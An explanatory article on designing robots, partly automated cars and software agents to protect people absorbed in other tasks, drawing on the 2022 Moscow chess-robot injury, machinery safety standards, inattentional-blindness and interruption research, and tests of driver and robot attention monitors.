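# Designing AI behavior for people who cannot attend to it

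## Why design for people who cannot watch the machine?

Many autonomous machines now work near people who are busy with something else. A robot arm hands parts to an assembly worker, a car steers itself while the driver reads, and a program tidies files for someone writing to a deadline. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, cites a 2024 survey in which 10% of respondents in industry reported using collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people instead of standing behind a fence. Designers have to decide how such a system should behave when the person is not watching. An accident at a chess tournament in Moscow in July 2022 is a simple example of what can go wrong, and people drew opposite lessons from it.

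Assembly's *How to Conduct a Robot Risk Assessment* describes the robot as a tabletop six-axis arm with a two-finger gripper, playing three opponents at once. One of them was a seven-year-old boy, among the strongest players in Moscow under the age of nine. In a video described by The Washington Times (2022), the arm removed a piece from the board, and the boy quickly moved one of his own onto the same square. As he set it down, the arm moved to grab the new piece and the gripper closed on his finger. Adults pulled at the gripper for about 15 seconds before he came free, while the robot's minders pushed buttons on a tablet to release him, Information Age (2022) reported. The grip broke his finger, but he played again the next day and finished the tournament in a cast, with volunteers writing down his moves.

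### Blaming the inattentive person

Two chess officials put at least part of the blame on the boy. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said a player has to give the robot time to respond and the boy had hurried. Sergey Smagin, another federation official, said there were safety rules. In The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022), he adds that the child probably broke them in time trouble "and didn't notice", and that this was the robot's first incident in 15 years of play. But Lazarev also told the Russian news agency TASS that the operators had apparently "overlooked some flaws" (translated in Angelova and McCluskey, 2022, *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*). Smagin wanted the children warned again and thought an additional protection system might be necessary.

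Accounts differ on whether the boy knew the rule. Lazarev said that the children had heard the instruction to wait. InDaily's *Chess robot breaks opponent's finger* (2022) says it is unclear whether anyone had given him safety instructions.

The robot manufacturer Universal Robots took the opposite view in *The recent chess robot incident should never have happened*. It called the officials' explanation "entirely unreasonable", because anyone could have foreseen that a chess player would concentrate on the game rather than the arm. The company argues that a proper risk assessment would have led to a soft gripper instead of a hard-edged one, and to sensors that let the arm move only when nobody was near. Universal Robots sells the kind of robot it recommends, so it had something to gain, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Robophilosophy's *Chess Robot Breaks Finger of Young Opponent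 at the Moscow Open*, a post on a robot ethics blog, makes the same argument that the robot should be the one to follow safety rules because a player is tense and absorbed.

Smagin's account supports this view more than it supports his. Time trouble, or having too few minutes left on the clock, is common in competitive chess. If players in time trouble break the rule to wait without noticing, the designer of a chess robot can predict that some of them will break it.

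Safety engineers call this kind of predictable lapse *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use that breaks the instructions but that a designer can predict from ordinary human behavior. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the new edition of the basic international standard for designing safe machines, gives nearly the same definition. It lists examples that a designer has to consider, including behavior that results from lack of concentration or stress, and the behavior of children. The Moscow accident involved both. Under this principle it matters less whether anyone told the boy to wait, because a designer has to plan for his early move whether it counts as foreseeable misuse or, if nobody told him, as ordinary use.

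The ISO draft also ranks protective measures. The first is inherently safe design, which removes or reduces the hazard, for example by limiting a moving part's force until it cannot injure. The second is guards and protective devices, for hazards that design cannot remove. Instructions and warnings come last, for whatever risk remains, and may not replace the first two. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, uses the same order and gives the reason that features built into a product are likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail and users might not follow instructions. In Moscow, the instruction "Wait for the robot" was relied on for protection that the standards assign to the gripper and the sensors.

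Fifteen years without an accident is a better argument, but the draft warns that an absence of accidents does not guarantee that an injury is improbable or would be mild. A robot can operate for a long time before a child replies quickly on the square where its gripper is working.

Both ISO documents define risk as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how probable it is. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether the person can avoid or limit the harm once it begins. Attention affects this last factor, because someone who sees a gripper coming can pull a hand away, but someone calculating a knight move may not react in time. A cautious designer therefore assumes that an absorbed person has no chance of avoiding the harm, and then checks whether the other factors keep the risk tolerable.

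European law has adopted the principle, though it did not apply at the Moscow tournament. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to include reasonably foreseeable misuse in their risk assessments. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs compensation for injuries caused by products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it was defective. The recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, include a machine user's lack of concentration and the foreseeable behavior of children in that use. The directive also allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, even where the designer should have planned for that person's carelessness.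 Manufacturers may have more room to defend themselves elsewhere. Monash Lens' *A robot breaks a seven-year-old's finger* points out that under Australian consumer law a manufacturer could try arguing, roughly as the chess officials did, that the consumer used the product in an unintended way.

The officials' position has some merit. The ISO/IEC guide does give users a part in reducing risk, which is to follow the information they receive, and no useful machine is harmless under every conceivable treatment. The ISO draft also notes that people have an incentive to defeat a safety measure that slows or obstructs their work, so if a robot stopped at every slight hand movement, people might soon turn off its sensors. But the principle covers only behavior that a designer can readily predict. That excludes a player who dismantles the gripper during a game, but clearly includes a seven-year-old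 who moves too soon.

### Bystander, partner, supervisor

The boy was the robot's *counterpart*, a person who works, plays or travels beside an AI system, or has delegated work to it, and can be affected by what it does. His *primary task*, the demanding activity that took his attention, was the game. *Defensive behavior* is behavior that keeps the counterpart safe even if they notice nothing and do nothing. This definition is meant to exclude robots that are safe only as long as people remember to wait for them.

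Defensive behavior often ends in a *safe state*, a condition the system can enter and hold without endangering anyone. For a moving arm with nothing in its grip, standing still is usually safe. If the gripper has closed on a finger, the safe state is an open gripper with the arm withdrawn, because a motionless gripper would keep squeezing. Designers have to work out the safe state for each situation in advance, since the absorbed person will not be able to tell the machine which state is safe.

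How a system should protect a person also depends on that person's relation to it. EU-OSHA uses a classification by Onnasch and colleagues, which distinguishes robots that only share a space with people, robots that share a goal with them, and robots that divide up the steps of one job with them. Scholtz (2003) had earlier proposed, in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, that people and robots need different information at different levels of interaction. For the safety of inattentive people, three relations matter most. A *bystander* shares only space with the system and may not know it is there. A *partner* shares the task, so the two must sometimes reach for the same object. The system's design relies on a *supervisor* to step in when the system cannot cope.

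A factory worker can be a bystander to a robot. Suppose she is bent over a metal housing, tightening bolts with both hands, while a robot arm next to her loads a different machine. The arm's work has nothing to do with hers, so she has no obligation to pay attention to it, but it can hit her head if she straightens up at the wrong moment. A warning beep may be hard to pick out from the other beeps in the hall. She may also miss a flashing light right in front of her because of *inattentional blindness*, the failure to see something in plain view when attention is on something else.

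The chess player was taking part in the game with the robot, which made it harder for him to keep his distance. Both had to reach onto the same small board, and the rules of the game brought them to the same square. He had to remember any warning given before the match just when he was thinking hardest about something else. A warning lamp beside the board would have required him to look away from the position.

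A surgeon is also a partner when she stitches a blood vessel while a robotic assistant holds tissue out of the way. If the assistant shifts its grip, it can tear the tissue or hide the vessel from view. She may hear an alarm, but turning to look at the assistant with a needle halfway through the vessel wall can also cause harm.

Drivers of partly automated cars supervise them. Suppose a driver is reading messages while the car steers, and it reaches roadworks it cannot handle and returns control to him. Though he hears the chime at once, he still has to look up, understand the lanes ahead and take hold of the wheel. If the car leaves him too few seconds to do this, it puts him in danger despite the warning.

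Someone who hands a job to a software agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, is another kind of supervisor. Suppose she asks it to clear out old files and goes back to writing her report. The agent may delete a folder she needs. It can ask first, but if she is in the middle of a sentence, she may click "yes" just to dismiss the question, and her click will be recorded as approval.

These relations can change quickly. The factory worker becomes a partner when she turns around to take a part from the arm. In Moscow, the minders with the tablet were in effect the robot's supervisors. They were close by and reacted, but the robot still broke the boy's finger. Even a supervisor who is free to watch can be too slow if the harm happens faster than the rescue.

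### Five kinds of defensive behavior

A chess robot could have protected the boy in several ways, and each is an example of a type of behavior that designers use in other machines.

The arm could *keep its distance*. A sensor above the board would detect a hand, and the arm would stay out until the hand had gone. Industrial robots do something similar when they slow or stop as a worker comes near. This approach suits bystanders best, but it slows partners down because the shared task keeps bringing them back within reach.

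It could *limit the harm on contact*, so that touching the robot at the wrong moment is unpleasant at worst. Robin Kirschner, a robotics researcher at the Technical University of Munich, explains that tactile robot arms sense contact with an obstacle and can stop in response, and that the arm in Moscow was not tactile. A tactile arm alone might not have saved the finger, since the injury came from the gripper closing and not from the arm's motion. The gripper also needed a weak or soft grip. EU-OSHA adds that a robot that has already touched someone could reverse its movement so that the person can get free. The tradeoff is lower performance, as collaborative robots carry less, reach less far and move more slowly than conventional ones.

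The arm could also *move aside* when it detects the boy's hand coming, leaving by a path that avoids the hand. This is harder than stopping because the machine has to predict where the hand is going, and a wrong prediction can put the arm in the hand's way.

The robot could also *signal*, with a light, a sound or a movement whose purpose is easy to read. Signals are easy to provide and sometimes enough. But by the strict definition, a signal alone is not defensive behavior, because it protects only a person who notices it and responds. It belongs in the set as a supplement to the other behaviors, which is how the standards treat warnings.

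Finally, the robot could *postpone the action or make it reversible*. It could leave the new piece alone until the boy had taken his hand back, and it could close the gripper in stages, opening again if it detected anything other than a chess piece. This is the most useful kind for software, which touches nobody. If an agent moves files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, the busy user has until the evening to discover the mistake. Postponement only works if the system can wait, and reversal only works if someone can still undo the action when they find out about it, which is impossible with an email that the recipient has already read.

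## How much does an absorbed person notice, and what does interrupting them cost?

Defensive behavior has to protect a person who notices nothing, even though most people working beside a machine do see it. Psychologists have studied how much busy people notice, usually by showing them something strange while they do another task and asking afterward whether they saw it.

### Missing what is in plain view

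In the best-known of these experiments, observers watched a video of two teams of three people, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs (Simons and Chabris, 1999, *Gorillas in our midst*). Each observer counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman who either carried an open umbrella or wore a gorilla suit, depending on the video, took five seconds to walk through the game. Of 192 observers, 46% missed her.

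Half of the videos consisted of separate recordings laid over each other, so the players looked transparent and were harder to follow. Even in the videos shot in a single take, a third of observers missed the woman. The gorilla was black, and 58% of those counting the black team's passes noticed it, against 27% of those counting the white team's. Designers tend to paint a hazard in a color unique in the room, which helps less than one would expect if the person is attending to something that looks different.

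Experts miss things too. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 articles. In one of them, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. Radiologists also overlook things that have medical meaning. When Williams and colleagues had 50 radiologists look for nodules in chest scans, two thirds failed to report a large breast mass in the final scan.

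De Cassai, Negro and colleagues (2021), in *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology*, found an even higher miss rate in a much larger group. In an online survey, they asked members of Facebook groups for anesthesiologists how they would manage five simulated patients before minor surgery. Each case included a chest X-ray, and the fifth X-ray had a gorilla's face inside the shadow of the heart. Of 699 anesthesiologists and trainees, 34 (4.9%) reported it.

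This figure doesn't show how many people failed to perceive the gorilla, because the survey never asked about it directly. De Cassai and colleagues counted people as noticing if they mentioned an animal or an abnormal heart shadow in reply to "Any comment on Patient 5?", so someone who saw the face and typed nothing counted as having missed it. Apart from the gorilla, all five cases used the same normal X-ray, which gave respondents a reason to skip it by the fifth case. De Cassai and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how many people saw the invitation, how long respondents looked at the image or how seriously they took the survey. They did test the image beforehand, and all 20 trainees who tried could see the face on a phone. The survey therefore shows that hundreds of professionals can fail to comment on a visible oddity, but it is weak evidence about what anesthesiologists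 notice with a real patient in front of them.

Hults and colleagues think many of the medical studies use the term inattentional blindness too loosely. In their view, a miss counts only if the person had no reason to expect the object, because people who expect something will spare some attention for it. A factory worker knows there is a robot arm beside her, so she may pay it some attention, although a sudden swing toward her head could still be unexpected. The miss rates from the gorilla studies therefore don't transfer directly to her.

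The usual method may also exaggerate how little people see. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with about 25,000 people. In the first, a red line appeared briefly while participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and 29% of them said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people had to guess which side the line had been on, 64% were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Later experiments showed that people lean toward answering "no" when they are unsure. So some of the people whom earlier studies classed as blind probably saw something. This changes little for safety, because an impression so faint that a person denies having it is unlikely to make them pull a hand away in time.

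### Visual load and mental load

*Cognitive load* is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task uses. The psychologist Nilli Lavie argues that whether a harder task makes people miss more depends on the kind of difficulty. *Blinded by the load* (Lavie, Beck and Konstantinou, 2014) reviews her load theory, which holds that perception has a limited capacity and that people cannot choose to leave any of it unused. A task with high *perceptual load*, such as finding one shape among many similar ones, takes up the whole capacity, so people don't see other things. An easy visual task leaves some capacity over, which goes to whatever else is in view, even if the person is trying to ignore it.

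Load on working memory has the opposite effect. People need working memory to keep track of what they should attend to, so someone holding a list of part numbers in mind becomes easier to distract. By this account, a worker inspecting fine scratches may miss the robot arm, while one memorizing part numbers may find its every movement distracting.

Several experiments support the link between perceptual load and blindness. When participants tracked letters moving around a screen, 71% noticed an unexpected cross if the letters moved slowly, and 32% did if they moved fast. Macdonald and Lavie found that high load made people worse at detecting a small shape even when they expected it and were looking for it. That is closer to the position of the factory worker, who knows about the arm. Lavie and colleagues also had 14 students judge the tilt of a faint striped patch while memorizing colored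 squares. The students needed a contrast of about 18% to judge the tilt reliably when they had one square to remember, and 27% when they had to remember six squares and their positions. Lavie and colleagues count this as perceptual load because the students had to take in the squares at the moment the patch appeared.

Researchers dispute perceptual load theory, especially its account of distraction. Benoni and Tsal (2013), in *Conceptual and methodological concerns in the theory of perceptual load*, object that the concept is circular. Without an independent measure of load, researchers may call a task high-load because it prevents distraction and then credit the load with preventing it. According to *Large inter-individual and intra-individual variability in the effect of perceptual load*, Marciano and Yeshurun found more distraction under high load in four of five experiments, the opposite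 of what the theory predicts.

*Reduction in distraction due to perceptual load* (Snowden and Gray, 2025) is the most recent challenge to perceptual load theory. Participants searched for a Z or an N among other letters while ignoring a letter in the middle of the screen. The theory predicts that a misleading middle letter will slow people down when the search is easy but have little effect when it is hard. In the first experiment, it slowed them by 197 milliseconds in the easy search and 202 in the hard one, after a correction for errors. Five more experiments, with different timings, positions and numbers of letters, also failed to find the predicted reduction. Snowden and Gray conclude that the theory is not ready for applied use.

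They measured distraction, not whether people missed an unexpected object, so they don't refute the evidence that a demanding visual task can hide things. That evidence is not uniform, though. When Simons and Chabris gave some observers a harder job, keeping separate counts of bounce passes and aerial passes, the share who missed the woman rose from 36% to 55%. In the single-take videos, it rose only from 29% to 38%, which could be chance. A designer can reasonably expect a visually demanding task to increase misses, but shouldn't assume that a worker with an easy task will see the robot.

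### Why people seldom look at a quiet machine

In the experiments so far, the object appeared in the scene people were already watching. A machine beside a worker is often outside it, so she has to look away from her task to see it at all. The SEEV model, which the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed, predicts how people divide their looking among different areas. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. *Integrating the HFACS Framework and Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping*, a paper on startled pilots, presents it as a weighted sum of these factors, which one can write as:

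P(A) = s·S − ef·Ef + ex·Ex + v·V

P(A) is the tendency to look at area A, and the small letters are weights. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* (Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues, 2021) defines the factors. Salience (S) is how strongly features of the area attract attention. Effort (Ef) is the work of looking there, such as turning one's head, and it lowers P(A). Expectancy (Ex) is how often the person expects something there to change, and value (V) is how much the area matters to the person's goals. A version for experts drops salience and effort and multiplies expectancy by value, on the reasoning that experts should look where important things happen often.

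Suppose the factory worker can look at the bolts she is tightening or at the robot arm. The bolts give her something new to check 30 times a minute. The arm does something that concerns her once in ten minutes, or 0.1 times a minute. She cares about being hit, so we give the arm ten times the value of the bolts. Multiplying rate by value gives 30 × 1 = 30 for the bolts and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the arm. If she divides her looking time in proportion, the arm gets 1/31 of it, about 3%.

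If each glance lasts half a second, she looks at the arm once every 15.5 seconds. If her glances are evenly spaced, a one-second swing toward her has a 1.5/15.5, or about 10%, chance of overlapping with one. If the engineers improve the arm so that it comes near her only once in 100 minutes, she looks at it every two and a half minutes, and the chance drops to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The less often a machine does something that matters, the less reason people have to look at it, and the more likely they are to miss it when it does. The worker is dividing her attention sensibly, given what she has seen the arm do.

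People do behave roughly like this. In the 1950s and 1960s, John Senders had participants watch a panel of dials and respond when a pointer crossed a limit. They gave more attention to dials whose pointers moved faster and so crossed more often. His measurements and those of a later replication imply that the fastest of six dials got about 18 to 20 percentage points more of the viewing time than the slowest. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) repeated the task with 33 students and sometimes blacked out everything except the dial they were looking at. The students then divided their attention much less effectively, which suggests they had relied on movement in their peripheral vision. So a moving arm within view may attract a glance, although these students had nothing to do except watch dials.

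Grundgeiger and colleagues studied a more absorbing task, having 61 anesthesiologists wear eye trackers while putting a breathing tube into a mannequin. The anesthesiologists spent about a quarter to a third of the time looking at the monitoring equipment while they ventilated the mannequin with a bag and mask. This fell to about 0.6% while they inserted the tube, when they spent more than 90% of the time looking at the mannequin. The simulated heart rate dropped suddenly from 74 to 51 beats a minute during the insertion. Overall, the anesthesiologists did poorly on questions about what had changed.

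### False alarms and reliable machines

An alarm is meant to draw attention to the machine when it matters, but when danger is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a hand is under a robot arm in one check out of 10,000, and a sensor detects 99% of those hands but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks when no hand is there. In a million checks, the sensor will give 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

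People learn from experience how far to trust an alarm. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms turned out to be true. Hospital staff who hear too many alarms respond late or stop responding, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million monitor alarms in one hospital's intensive care units in 31 days. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythm that they checked, 89% were false. A less sensitive alarm would sound less often but miss more emergencies, so adjusting the threshold alone won't solve the problem.

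People with other work to do are more likely to miss a machine's failures when it almost never fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges, and asked them to catch any failure the automation missed. People whose automation was consistently reliable caught far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied. They did well with either kind when watching the gauges was their only task, but someone who works beside a machine or delegates to it nearly always has other work. Psychologists call this *automation complacency*, though a worker who has seen a machine behave well for a year has good reason to look elsewhere.

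### What an interruption costs

A signal so loud or intrusive that nobody can miss it will also interrupt the work. *Interruption cost* is the time, errors and effort that an interruption adds to the primary task.

In *Memory for Goals* (2002), Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton explain where much of this cost comes from. They treat an intention, such as "tighten the fourth bolt next", as a memory with a level of activation, and the most active goal decides what the person does. Each time the person brings a goal to mind its activation rises, and between those times it fades. Apart from a constant, the relation is:

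activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the time since they formed it. During an interruption, T keeps growing while n usually doesn't. For a goal to be equally active when it is four times as old, the person must have brought it to mind twice as many times in total. The interrupting task also sets up new goals that compete with the original one.

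People should therefore resume a task more easily if they have a moment before the switch to memorize their next step. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) found that people who had eight seconds' warning of an interruption resumed their main task faster than people who had none. A cue that reminds people of their goal should also help, such as a wrench left on the next bolt or a cursor blinking in an unfinished sentence. A pop-up that covers the sentence hides that cue when the writer needs it.

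Even brief interruptions can cause mistakes. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had people perform a series of steps in a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they lost their place, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Dismissing a dialog box may take about that long.

How much an interruption disrupts someone also depends on when it comes. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) divided computer tasks into steps and timed interruptions for moments of predicted low or high mental load. Low-load moments tend to fall at the boundary between subtasks, when the person has finished one thing and has little to hold in mind for the next. People found interruptions at the better moments less annoying and frustrating, and thought the system more considerate. The study found clear benefits in how people felt, but not in how quickly they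 worked. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), who also chose boundaries by their mental workload, did find that people resumed their tasks faster after interruptions at the best ones. Both studies used short desk tasks whose structure the researchers knew in advance. A surgeon's next boundary may be many minutes away, and some messages are too urgent to hold until then.

A machine can take up people's attention even when it is silent. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use AI agents daily. An agent might finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment, so users who turned to other work still had to keep it in mind. Ten of the 12 often watched the agent run to catch mistakes, though this tended to feel like wasted time. One of them said runs finished without their noticing "all the time", even when they were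 watching for it. The group is small, but their experience suggests that a system that never interrupts should at least let people know when they can safely forget about it.

### Can training or expertise remove the limits?

Trained workers sometimes notice more than students watching a basketball video. Hults and colleagues cite a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers, whose work teaches them to look for guns in cars.

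Experience can make no difference to whether experts notice an object irrelevant to their work, or can even make them less likely to notice it. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to compare prints. In the last pair, half of each group saw a print with a large gorilla blended into its ridges. Nine of the 20 novices noticed it, but only two of the 20 analysts did, although the analysts matched prints more accurately and spent about twice as long on that pair. With a small gorilla at the edge of the print, the groups did not differ reliably. The samples are small, and the gap for the large gorilla is not significant when counting only people who mentioned it unprompted. A plausible explanation for the gap is that analysts learn to disregard uneven pressure and thick ridges, and the large gorilla looked like both.

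Selecting people for ability or experience doesn't look promising either. A meta-analysis of 38 articles, cited by Hults and colleagues, found little sign that people who score well on tests of attention, memory or reasoning are better at noticing unexpected objects. In the study by Grundgeiger and colleagues, senior anesthesiologists looked at the monitors while inserting the tube as little as junior ones did. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review concluded that automation complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

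Training is still worthwhile because workers can learn which movements to expect and where to watch for them. But watching takes attention from the main task, and under high perceptual load people often miss even what they are trying to detect. Training also cannot prepare workers for a failure that the designer did not foresee.

### Design constraints

In the studies above, between 29% and 95% of participants failed to report a visible object, depending on the object, the task and how the researchers asked, so designers have no single noticing rate to use in a risk assessment. Where the possible harm is serious, it is safest to assume that nobody notices. A robot's limits on speed, force and distance must then protect the worker even without warning lights or sounds. The robot should not relax these limits when the worker is facing it, since radiologists looked directly at a gorilla without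 noticing it.

People who are busy with other work cannot be the only protection against a rare failure, and they monitor a system less well as it becomes more reliable. If the design needs someone to step in, the machine has to detect the problem itself and give the person time to notice the signal, leave the current task and understand the situation, as a driver must when a car hands back control. Each false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next alarm, so an alarm should sound only when the person can do something useful about it right away. The system can log other events.

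Most messages can wait until the person finishes a step in their work, if the machine first enters a safe state. A robot arm that needs a new tray of parts can stop well clear of the worker and ask for the tray after she has tightened the last bolt. A software agent can delay a deletion until its user has finished her paragraph, then ask about it in a corner of the screen that leaves the paragraph visible.

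## Can a system tell whether someone is paying attention to it?

Designing for a person who notices nothing is safe, but it makes a robot move cautiously even beside someone who is watching it closely. A robot that could tell who was attending to it might keep its most cautious behavior for everyone else. Many systems now make an *attention estimate*, a guess from gaze, posture or behavior about whether a person is attending to them. Much of the evidence comes from cars. European rules that took effect in July 2026 require a distraction warning system in all new cars (Shu, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*).

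### What the estimate is based on

Most systems start with the face. A camera locates points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, and software uses them to calculate which way the head is pointing. If the eyes are clearly visible, it can also estimate the direction of gaze. It then checks whether the person is facing the thing that matters, such as the road or the robot. Usually the system reacts only after the person has looked away for a set time, so that a blink or a quick glance doesn't count as distraction.

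Body movement gives indirect evidence. If a worker's hands stop moving while a robot holds out a part, the worker may be unsure what the robot will do next. Some cars check only whether the driver is holding the wheel, but a driver can do that while reading a phone. Kazmierczak (2022), of the motoring organization AAA, presented tests of four partly automated cars. When the driver was looking down, the cars with cameras gave an alert 50 seconds sooner than those that monitored the steering wheel.

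Physiological signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity can change with mental effort that doesn't show on the face, but they also change for other reasons. Heavy traffic might affect a driver's skin conductance as much as a wandering mind does. *Are Electrodermal Activity-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction Robust* (2025) investigates this problem in a simulator. Measuring many of these signals also requires electrodes or other devices on the body, which restrict movement.

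A system can also count the alarms a person misses. This doesn't require a camera pointed at their face, but it detects inattention only after they have missed an alarm, when they may already be in danger.

### How accurate are the cameras in cars?

*Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* (Wu, Nartey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 studies and found many accuracy figures above 90%. One camera system scored 99.7% on a standard set of images of distracted drivers. Performance fell in ordinary driving, when the light changed, the driver turned their head or something covered part of the face. A system that estimated which area drivers were looking at was right 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the time of day and whether they wore glasses. Only 12 of the 85 studies directly examined cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over.

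A single accuracy figure can also mislead. If 20% of drivers are distracted, a detector that calls everyone attentive is 80% accurate but catches no distraction. Judging a detector requires knowing both how much distraction it catches and how many attentive people it wrongly flags. *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision* reports both for 27 people who acted out a set of behaviors. The system caught every glance to the left, right, up and down, but it wrongly flagged 7 of the 27 people, about a quarter, when they were sitting normally and facing forward.

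Tests that stage only distraction don't measure false alarms. VTTI's *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025) evaluated a dashboard camera for trucks on tasks chosen by the study's sponsor. Work Truck, a trade magazine, reported that the camera detected 100% of smartphone distractions. That is a good result for phones, but it doesn't show how often the camera would interrupt a driver who was watching the road.

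What Car?'s *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025) tested six new cars for false alerts and missed distractions by driving each twice around a ten-mile loop, first attentively and then with staged distractions. Four cars gave no false alerts on the attentive drive. The MG gave two and the Leapmotor three, including one when the driver glanced sideways while approaching a junction. On the distracted drive, the Leapmotor missed three-second looks at the touchscreen and into the driver's lap. The Mazda, which did best, took a reasonable three seconds to warn a driver who was looking down. Two drives per car is a small test, but the differences are large for systems that all meet the same legal requirement.

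A detector may also work better for some people than for others. The driver of the Lexus got repeated warnings until they raised the seat enough for the camera to see their eyes. ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* argues that a safety system is only as good as its performance in the case it handles worst. A factory that tests a detector on young volunteers of similar height could easily miss that case.

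It is hard to tell whether a driver is paying enough attention, partly because how much is enough depends on the road. A driver looking at a phone at a red light may not need a warning, but does once the car starts creeping toward the one in front. In *TriDrive*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people judge 509 moments from real drives, of which 63 deserved a warning. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen moment that deserved a warning above one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. A model trained to reproduce the attention warnings of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, scored 0.563 when people drove manually and 0.746 when the assistance was on. Wang and colleagues' detector, which also uses data about the road and the car, scored 0.725 in manual driving and 0.664 with assistance on.

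So even the better detector in each situation ranked about one in four pairs of moments in the wrong order. The result for assisted driving is also uncertain, because only 32 of those moments deserved a warning. When 14 drivers tried both systems on the road, they rated the new one's warnings as more appropriate and better timed, but also more annoying. Seven preferred it, four preferred openpilot and three had no preference. US road safety officials plan to study a similar monitor that combines gaze and heart rate variability with the car's lane position and the time to a collision, according to a notice in the Federal Register.

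Annoyance matters because people can switch a monitor off, and *What Car?* says many drivers do. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a more encouraging survey result, with 87% of 3,475 American owners saying they drove with the camera system on for most or all trips. But the survey covered only one manufacturer's system, and people may tolerate a good monitor much better than a bad one.

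### Eyes on the machine, mind elsewhere

Researchers commonly divide driver distraction into visual, manual and cognitive types, as *Enhancing Driver Monitoring Systems Based on Novel Multi-Task Fusion Algorithm* explains. A camera can detect when a driver's eyes leave the road or a hand leaves the wheel, but it records much less evidence of distraction when the driver faces forward while thinking about an argument at work.

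Estimating attention from head direction assumes that the person's eyes point the same way as their head, that they perceive what they are looking at, and that they understand it well enough to act. The radiologists who didn't report the gorilla had looked straight at it without perceiving it. Likewise, a worker facing a robot arm may be thinking about the next bolt and not notice the arm.

A system can also mistake attention for distraction. *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection* (2025) warns that systems with only a driver-facing camera may classify a driver as distracted when they turn to check a side road. A factory worker who looks at her bolts may still know where the arm is, because she has just checked or can see it moving at the edge of her vision.

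### Two experiments with robots

Robots that estimate attention have been tested much less than cars that do so. Moraes, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Attention Estimation Pipeline for Adaptive HRI Using an Expressive Robotic Head*, built a talking robotic head that pauses when its camera detects that the listener's head has stayed turned beyond a set angle for long enough. Ten people each took part in four trials. In the ten trials where the robot could pause and the person looked away on purpose, for example at a phone, it paused every time and resumed in nine. But it also paused in three of the ten trials with no planned distraction. These people may have briefly looked away, or the detector may have been wrong. The experiment had no independent record of attention to show which.

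Moraes and colleagues also ran a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images, on the same camera's pictures to label whether the person was attending to the robot, a phone or something else. These labels did not control the robot. The labels and the head-angle measurement are both plausible measures of attention, but they disagreed in 251 of 464 comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can pause when a head turns, but it did not test whether the listener's mind was on the conversation or whether pausing makes anyone safer. The robot's mistakes also had minor consequences, since an unnecessary pause in the trials without planned distraction lasted about three seconds.

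*A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (Xiong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) estimated the workload of people assembling a gearbox with a robot arm. One depth camera tracked the head, upper body and hands, and software classified the person as occupied with the assembly, the stored parts, the instructions or the robot. The software gave head direction the most weight and changed the classification only when more than half of the recent frames agreed. It then calculated a single workload score from how much time people spent on each area, how often they switched, and how long their hands stayed nearly still during an unfinished exchange with the robot.

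Ten people did the task at three levels of difficulty, and their ratings of their workload rose with each level. The camera-based score was significantly correlated with features of the heartbeat in seven of the nine people with complete data. Xiong and colleagues don't report how strong the correlations were or whether they were positive or negative, so the score might rise with a heart measure in one person and fall with it in another. They suggest that a robot could slow down or change the timing of a handover when the score rises, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test whether the score predicts that someone will miss the robot's movement, a prediction that a safety system would need.

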